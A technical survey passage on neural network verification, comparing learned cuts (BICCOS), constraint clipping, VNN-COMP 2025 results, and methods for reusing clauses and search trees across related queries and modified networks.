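Since one pass of shortening leaves many phases in place, starting from short paths helps. BICCOS therefore searches breadth-first, taking the subproblems with the fewest splits first. A dead end after four splits gives a cut with at most four variables, and the verifier finds it early enough to use it in most of the tree. β-CROWN's search was slightly closer to depth-first, because depth-first search uses memory more efficiently.

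BICCOS can begin by growing several trees with different first splits, because cuts that it fails to shorten can help only in other trees. All the trees share their cuts. In the experiments, this phase lasted five rounds, and in each round the verifier split the 50 subproblems with the best bounds into 400 new ones. After this phase, the verifier keeps all the cuts but only the tree that it has expanded most often.

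This preliminary search, which has the same purpose as NeuralSAT's restarts, took 2 to 10 seconds in the tests. Shortening took another 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard queries. Neither is worthwhile on a query that the verifier could settle almost immediately.

### What the cuts gained

On two large sets of 200 queries each from the 2024 competition, BICCOS proved 125 queries on CIFAR-100 and 140 on Tiny ImageNet, while β-CROWN proved 119 and 135. According to Zhou and colleagues, no verifier could prove more than 168 of the CIFAR-100 queries or 157 of the Tiny ImageNet queries. They also tested seven smaller image networks, including CNN-B-Adv, which was trained on CIFAR images. On that network, BICCOS proved 54.5% of the images robust and β-CROWN proved 47.5%.

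These results use BICCOS's automatic setting, which decides for each problem whether to search several trees and whether to add cuts from CPLEX. The paper also tests the parts separately. The table shows the percentage of queries proved.

| Test set | β-CROWN | CPLEX cuts only | BICCOS, one tree | BICCOS, several trees | BICCOS, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
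| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| oval22 (30 CIFAR queries) | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The most informative comparison is between the one-tree version and β-CROWN. Both use the same branch-and-bound method and rule for choosing neurons, and the one-tree version differs only in its cuts and its breadth-first order. The order should make no difference without shared cuts, so the comparison is close to switching learned constraints on and off. The tests of DeepCDCL, Picid and NeuralSAT never included such a comparison. The one-tree version proved more queries than β-CROWN on all ten sets in the paper, by 1.5 to about 7 percentage points.

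Searching several trees added little. It did better than searching one tree on two of the ten sets, worse on four and the same on four. According to the paper's text, it raised the result on CNN-B-Adv to 54.5%, but the reported result for that version is 52.5%. The other two percentage points came with the automatic setting. On oval22, too, most of the gain seems to come from CPLEX, because its cuts alone did better than either version of BICCOS without those cuts.

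The number of cuts is small by the standards of SAT solvers. The one-tree version used an average of 163 per query on CNN-B-Adv, where the average number of subproblems fell from 18,106 to 9,804. On another network, CNN-A-Mix-4, the average number of subproblems rose from 1,566 to 26,609. These averages are hard to compare because each appears to include only the queries that version proved, and harder queries need more subproblems. On CNN-A-Mix-4, BICCOS verified 55% of the images and β-CROWN verified 51%.

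Zhou and colleagues also gave their BICCOS cuts to an ordinary mixed-integer solver and compared it with Venus2, which passes its dependencies between neurons to such a solver. Although Venus2 also splits the problem into easier parts first, the solver with the cuts was faster on all four sets they tried, so the cuts are useful even without the GPU.

The tests leave out a version that adds full-path cuts without shortening them, so they do not show how much the shortening contributes. They also leave out a version that uses the same clauses only for unit propagation, which would show whether using them as inequalities is worthwhile.

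### Clip-and-Verify: constraints that stay in their branch

A year later, much the same group presented Clip-and-Verify at NeurIPS 2025. It also makes further use of constraints that the verifier has already derived, but it does not carry them from one branch to another. The constraints come from the splits made so far and from the formula for the output bound.

The output formula is useful when a verifier splits the input region. A bound that fails to prove the property for a whole region often proves it for part of the region. Zhou and colleagues cut that part away and continue with the rest. In the two-neuron network, a slope of 1 for x3 gives x5 ≤ (5x1 − x2)/6 − 1. A counterexample needs x5 > −0.25, so it also needs 5x1 − x2 > 4.5. Within the input box, this is possible only if x1 is above 0.5 and x2 is below 0.5, which leaves about a sixth of the region. In this smaller box, x4 is at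 most 0.5, so x5 is at most −0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the query is UNSAT without any splitting.

Relaxed clipping, the quicker of the method's two versions, shrinks the box but loses some information. In the branch with x1 + x2 ≥ 1, the smaller box gives a lower bound of −1 for a neuron whose input is x1 + x2, although the constraint gives 1.

Complete clipping keeps the constraint and finds the best multiplier for it. As the multiplier grows, the bound rises and then falls along straight segments, and it can change direction only where the coefficient of some input becomes zero. The method sorts these points and picks the best, which gives the exact optimum for a single constraint. In the example above, that point is β = 0.5, where the x2 terms cancelled. If there are several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took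 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten steps. On large networks, Zhou and colleagues apply complete clipping only to the neurons that seem most likely to improve the output bound.

They tested clipping with and without BICCOS, so the effects of both are visible. All four versions split on phases:

| Version | CIFAR-100, queries proved | Tiny ImageNet, queries proved | CNN-B-Adv, images proved |
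|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 119 | 135 | 47.0% |
| BICCOS | 121 | 138 | 51.0% |
| Clipping | 126 | 140 | 49.0% |
| Clipping and BICCOS | 131 | 144 | 51.5% |

BICCOS gained less here than in its own paper, with two queries instead of six on CIFAR-100, three instead of five on Tiny ImageNet, and 4 points instead of 7 on CNN-B-Adv. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference. Clipping helped more than learned cuts on the two large sets but less on CNN-B-Adv. The two methods also work well together, as BICCOS added five queries on CIFAR-100 and four on Tiny ImageNet when clipping was on.

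Combining clipping with BICCOS's cuts requires some care, because clipping tightens the bounds of hidden neurons in one branch. If BICCOS kept those bounds when it checked a shortened cut, the cut could be wrong in other branches.

Clipping reduced the number of subproblems most when the verifier split on inputs. The 96% reduction mentioned earlier comes from a set of control networks verified this way, so it doesn't measure the effect of clipping on searches over phases. The table compares α,β-CROWN without clipping and with complete clipping. Times are totals over all proved queries.

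| Set | Subproblems (millions) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Control networks (lsnc) | 142.3 / 5.3 | 115 / 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 / 1.5 | 281 / 169 |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 / 2.1 | 1,581 / 2,846 |

Reducing the number of subproblems does not always shorten the search. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time, and relaxed clipping was faster, at 1,194 seconds. Complete clipping helped most on very hard queries. For one network that controls a drone, α,β-CROWN could not finish the proof within three days, but with complete clipping it took 29 hours.

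Clipping also works for networks without ReLUs, whose neurons may not have two phases that clauses can refer to. On a small vision transformer, it raised the share of proved queries from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

### Where the tools stand in the competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranked seven tools on 16 sets of queries. The best tool in each set gets 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the maximum is 1,600. According to the competition's report, α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT second:

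| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 |

The organisers also published a second ranking because rounding makes some counterexamples break the property on one computer but not on another. This ranking accepts a counterexample that falls short of breaking the property by no more than a millionth. α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600, so it was the best tool in every set. NeuralSAT kept second place with 1,360.1 points, but its wrong answers rose from 5 to 17 because 12 of its UNSAT answers no longer counted as correct. The figures do not show whether a wrong clause, a wrong bound or a harmless difference in rounding caused the wrong answers.

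The top two tools overlap in method, so their ranking is not a direct comparison of branch and bound with clause learning. α,β-CROWN's entry included both BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify, and NeuralSAT uses GPU bound propagation and handles many branches in parallel. The organisers observe that the best tools are converging on bound propagation with branch and bound. DeepCDCL and Picid, whose designs rely most on short learned clauses, are not among the seven.

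The 2026 results for individual sets are just as mixed. α,β-CROWN was among the best on ACAS Xu, and NeuralSAT was among the best on the queries made from Boolean formulas. NeuralSAT's listed code was the same as in 2025, so any change in its rank between the two years would be due more to its rivals and the choice of queries than to its own technique.

Rankings also depend on how much a team tunes its tool and how many sets it enters. Teams chose their tools' settings themselves in both years, as Ladner and colleagues confirm for 2026. NeuralSAT's developers, however, say they do not tune their tool. In 2025, nnenum solved 495 more queries than NNV but finished behind it, largely because nnenum entered only 11 of the 16 sets and NNV entered 15.

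A single score also doesn't show which queries a verifier solves. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* measured how much each verifier adds to a group of others and found that the leading verifiers complement each other strongly. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other did not.

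## Can clauses learned in one query be reused in the next?

Many tasks need a long series of queries about one network, and most verifiers start each query from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues changed Marabou so that it carries learned clauses from one query to the next, and tested it on three such tasks:

- **Finding the largest safe perturbation.** One query settles whether changes of up to, say, 0.03 per pixel can alter a label. To find the limit, a program has to try one size after another.
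- **Splitting the input region.** If a query takes too long, the program cuts the region in half and runs a query on each half.
- **Explaining a prediction.** The program looks for a small set of input features, such as pixels, that fix the prediction whatever values the others take. It lets some features vary and asks whether the prediction can change. If it frees one pixel at a time, it needs as many queries as the image has pixels.

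### When a clause stays valid

Query A refines query B if both concern the same network and A's input region and set of bad outputs are contained in B's. Any clause learned for B also holds for A.

A clause learned for the larger query rules out a combination of phases because no input in the larger region both produces those phases and has a bad output. Any counterexample to the smaller query lies in the larger region, and its output is also bad for the larger query. Its phases are the same in both queries, since they depend only on the input and the network. No counterexample to the smaller query can therefore have the ruled-out phases, so the clause holds for that query too.

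A learned clause can become invalid when the next query allows more inputs or counts more outputs as bad, even in a network with one neuron. Suppose y = ReLU(x), x is between −1 and 0.4, and outputs with y ≥ 0.5 are bad. An active neuron outputs at most 0.4, so the verifier learns ¬v, where v means that the neuron is active. If the upper bound on x rises to 1, x = 0.8 is a counterexample with an active neuron, and a verifier that kept the clause would miss it. The same happens if the input range stays the same but the threshold drops to 0.3, because x = 0.35 is then a counterexample.

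The verifier also learns the clause v in the original query, since an inactive neuron outputs 0. It happens to stay correct in both larger queries, but the verifier would have to recheck it before using it.

### Which clauses carry over in a search over radii

A query with a smaller radius refines one with a larger radius, so clauses can only pass downwards. Suppose a network is safe at radius 0 and has a counterexample at 0.08. A search might go like this:

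| Radius tried | Result | Inherits clauses from | Limit lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | SAT | – | 0 and 0.04 |
| 0.02 | UNSAT | 0.04 | 0.02 and 0.04 |
| 0.03 | timeout | 0.04 | 0.02 and 0.04 |
| 0.025 | UNSAT | 0.04 and 0.03 | 0.025 and 0.04 |
| 0.0325 | SAT | 0.04 | 0.025 and 0.0325 |

The timeout at 0.03 leaves the interval unchanged, and the program next tries a radius a quarter of the way up that interval. This query can reuse the clauses from the unfinished run, because each clause records one dead end in the search tree and is valid even if the verifier never finishes the rest of the tree.

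However, when a run closes the whole search tree and returns UNSAT, no later query uses its clauses. After UNSAT at radius 0.02, every later radius is larger, so the clauses may not hold there. In the task that splits input regions, the program splits a region only after a timeout, so a proved region leads to no queries on smaller parts of it. In the search for features, UNSAT lets the program free the tested features permanently, which enlarges the region for later queries, and the clauses may not hold in the larger region.

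### What happens at each node

The verifier keeps a pool of clauses, sorted by the query that produced them. At the start of a query, it loads the clauses from all eligible earlier queries into a fresh copy of CaDiCaL. (SAT solvers have long reused clauses between related formulas in a similar way.) Then, at each node of the search tree:

1. The verifier propagates bounds as usual. If they close the node, it adds a new clause to the pool and to CaDiCaL.
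2. Otherwise, it passes the phases fixed so far to CaDiCaL as assumptions, which are literals that the solver treats as true for this one call.
3. If the clauses contradict the assumptions, the verifier closes the node. If they force more phases, it adds these to its bounds before it chooses the next split.

The verifier records full-path clauses without shortening them, but it skips a new clause if the pool already has one from the same query whose literals are a subset of the new clause's.

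Long clauses are somewhat more likely to be useful here than in a single search, because the assumptions include phases implied by the bounds as well as the verifier's decisions. A smaller input region makes more neurons stable, so some literals of an old clause may already be false before the first split. But another literal may already be true, in which case the clause has no effect.

### The three experiments

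The table compares Marabou with and without reuse. A propagation is either a node closed or a phase forced by the clauses.

| | Safe radius | Input splitting | Feature sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 491 | 70 |
| Average time without reuse (s) | 315.6 | 84.1 | – |
| Average time with reuse (s) | 233.5 | 43.9 | – |
| Solved without reuse | 160 | 489 | – |
| Solved with reuse | 185 | 491 | – |
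| Clauses recorded per task | 107.4 | 7.9 | 92.1 |
| Propagations per task | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

For the first task, Elsaleh and colleagues used a digit-recognition network with two layers of 256 neurons and searched for each image's safe radius to within 0.001. Reuse cut the average time by 26%, but more than 800 of the 1,000 images remained unsolved with or without reuse.

The input-splitting queries came from a spacecraft docking project. It trains a neural network as a Lyapunov certificate, a function meant to prove that the controller brings the spacecraft to its target while avoiding unsafe states. A verifier looks for states that break the certificate's conditions, and the project adds any it finds to the training data. This produced 680 queries, of which 189 needed no splitting and so had no earlier clauses to reuse. For the other 491, the first attempt had a limit of 5 seconds, each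 split raised the limit by 50%, and the whole task had a limit of 1,200 seconds. Reusing clauses made these queries 1.92 times as fast on average.

The third task used images of traffic signs. Queries that ended in SAT or a timeout recorded clauses in only 70 of 1,000 cases, so the other cases could not benefit from reuse. Reuse reduced the average feature set from 848.5 to 844.2 features, about 0.5%. It helped more with how quickly the set shrank. The version with reuse was level or slightly behind for the first 20 seconds, then tended to reach smaller sets sooner.

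### Can so few propagations explain the speedups?

In the input-splitting test, the verifier averaged 1.7 propagations per task, alongside a saving of 40 seconds. The paper also describes the 1.7 as an average per verification attempt, and one task can involve many attempts. It is not obvious how the clauses could save so much time. Each clause comes from a path that the bounds had already closed, and bounds are normally at least as tight in a smaller region, so the verifier would close the same path again on reaching it.

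A clause saves more work if it forces a neuron's phase before the verifier would have split on that neuron. Near the top of the tree, one forced phase can remove a large part of the search, so a few propagations might be enough. The paper does not report the number of nodes visited with and without reuse, which would show whether this happened.

Part of the gain may also come from keeping the encoded network in memory between queries. Elsaleh and colleagues let Marabou do this and add or remove constraints as needed, instead of rebuilding everything each time. They do not say whether the version without clause reuse could do the same. If it could not, the difference would matter most in a series of many short queries, such as input splitting, where the speedup was largest. Timeouts explain little of the speedup, because even counting the two unsolved queries as 1,200 seconds each would add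 only about 5 seconds to the average.

Shorter clauses would apply more often. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, addresses this. Before the search, its method temporarily fixes each open neuron in each phase and runs a quick bound calculation. If making neuron 1 inactive forces neuron 2 to be active, the method records v1 ∨ v2, much as Venus records dependencies.

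A SAT solver uses these clauses to prune nodes and to shorten the clauses the verifier learns from dead ends. To shorten a clause, it assumes all the phases that led to the dead end and checks for a contradiction. If propagation through the two-literal clauses alone produces one, at most two of the phases are responsible, so a clause of any length shrinks to one or two literals. Otherwise, the method adds the phases one at a time, starting with those that tighten the bounds most, until it reaches a contradiction.

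With the full method, Marabou and α,β-CROWN proved up to 34% more queries UNSAT. Davis and Wu use the clauses within a single query, but by the refinement rule, any clause found for a large input region would also hold for a smaller region inside it.

### Reusing splits when clauses are not valid

When the input region grows, a verifier can still reuse its old splits. The leaves of a finished search tree cover every phase pattern, whatever the query, so the verifier can start from them and compute new bounds for each. If the new bounds don't verify a leaf, the verifier splits it further. This is sound because it doesn't rely on anything proved in the old query.

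De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use this method to find which features fix a prediction. On a network with 100 neurons, it cut the average time per traffic-sign image from 477 to 275 seconds. They also start each query's search for a counterexample from the point that came closest to changing the label in the previous query, and vary only the newly freed features. Adding this second kind of reuse cut the average to 55 seconds.

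Reusing the leaves did not help on networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 neurons. De Palma and colleagues think that with so many neurons, a split that helped one query is unlikely to help the next. Old leaves can also slow a verifier down, because it has to compute bounds for each one. Their program therefore discards the leaves when there are too many. It also discards them after a timeout when testing features one by one, since they would probably cause another timeout. Old clauses never create new subproblems in this way, although checking them takes time.

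### When the network itself changes

Developers often modify a network after verifying it, for example by rounding its weights to save memory. The old clauses may then be wrong, because the same input can produce different phases and a different output. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a verifier that reuses the old search tree and computes new bounds for its leaves. IVAN first removes splits that barely improved the bounds on the old network. When it needs new splits, it favours neurons whose splits worked well before.

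On image classifiers with rounded weights, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting again, by the geometric mean. Ugare and colleagues also tested its two parts separately on five networks, each rounded to 16 and to 8 bits. Starting from the old tree's leaves was 0.75 to 2.51 times as fast as starting again, and was slower in one case. Using the old tree only to choose which neurons to split was 1.13 to 2.71 times as fast, and beat reusing the leaves in nine of the ten cases. Using both was 1.25 to 4.43 times as fast.

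Two other methods change the order in which the verifier revisits the old subproblems. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) starts from a Reluplex search tree. If the old network had a counterexample, the method first tries the leaves nearest to the one that contained it. Olive, introduced in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), ranks subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. In tests on 1,445 queries, Olive did clearly better than earlier methods when there was a counterexample and about as well as IVAN when the property held.

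Clauses can be reused after the network changes if the old and new networks have a known relationship. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) uses this in a method that verifies a simplified network first. The method merges neurons in a way that can only raise the output, so if the simplified network never exceeds a limit, neither does the original. If the verifier finds a counterexample that is not a counterexample for the original network, it splits a merged neuron back into two and tries again.

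Suppose a merged neuron m stands for neurons 1 and 2, both of which raise the output when their values grow. The verifier finds that the simplified network has no counterexample with m active. After m is split, neurons 1 and 2 cannot both be active in a counterexample, which gives the clause ¬v1 ∨ ¬v2. If they were, m would have been active on the same input, and the simplified network's output would have been at least as high. (Since m's input is at least as large as that of either neuron, the same argument seems to allow the stronger clauses ¬v1 and ¬v2.)

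The verifier can use such a clause only if it has made the same splits in the earlier layers and in the neuron's own layer as when it found the dead end. It must also have split on every neuron in the later layers and fixed each in the phase that favours a high output.

On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, reusing clauses reduced timeouts from 125 to 102. The average number of search states fell by 21.5%, from 7.2 to 5.6. The version with reuse was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, partly because the extra bookkeeping took nearly 10% of the running time. Elboher and colleagues suggest watched literals as one way to reduce this overhead.
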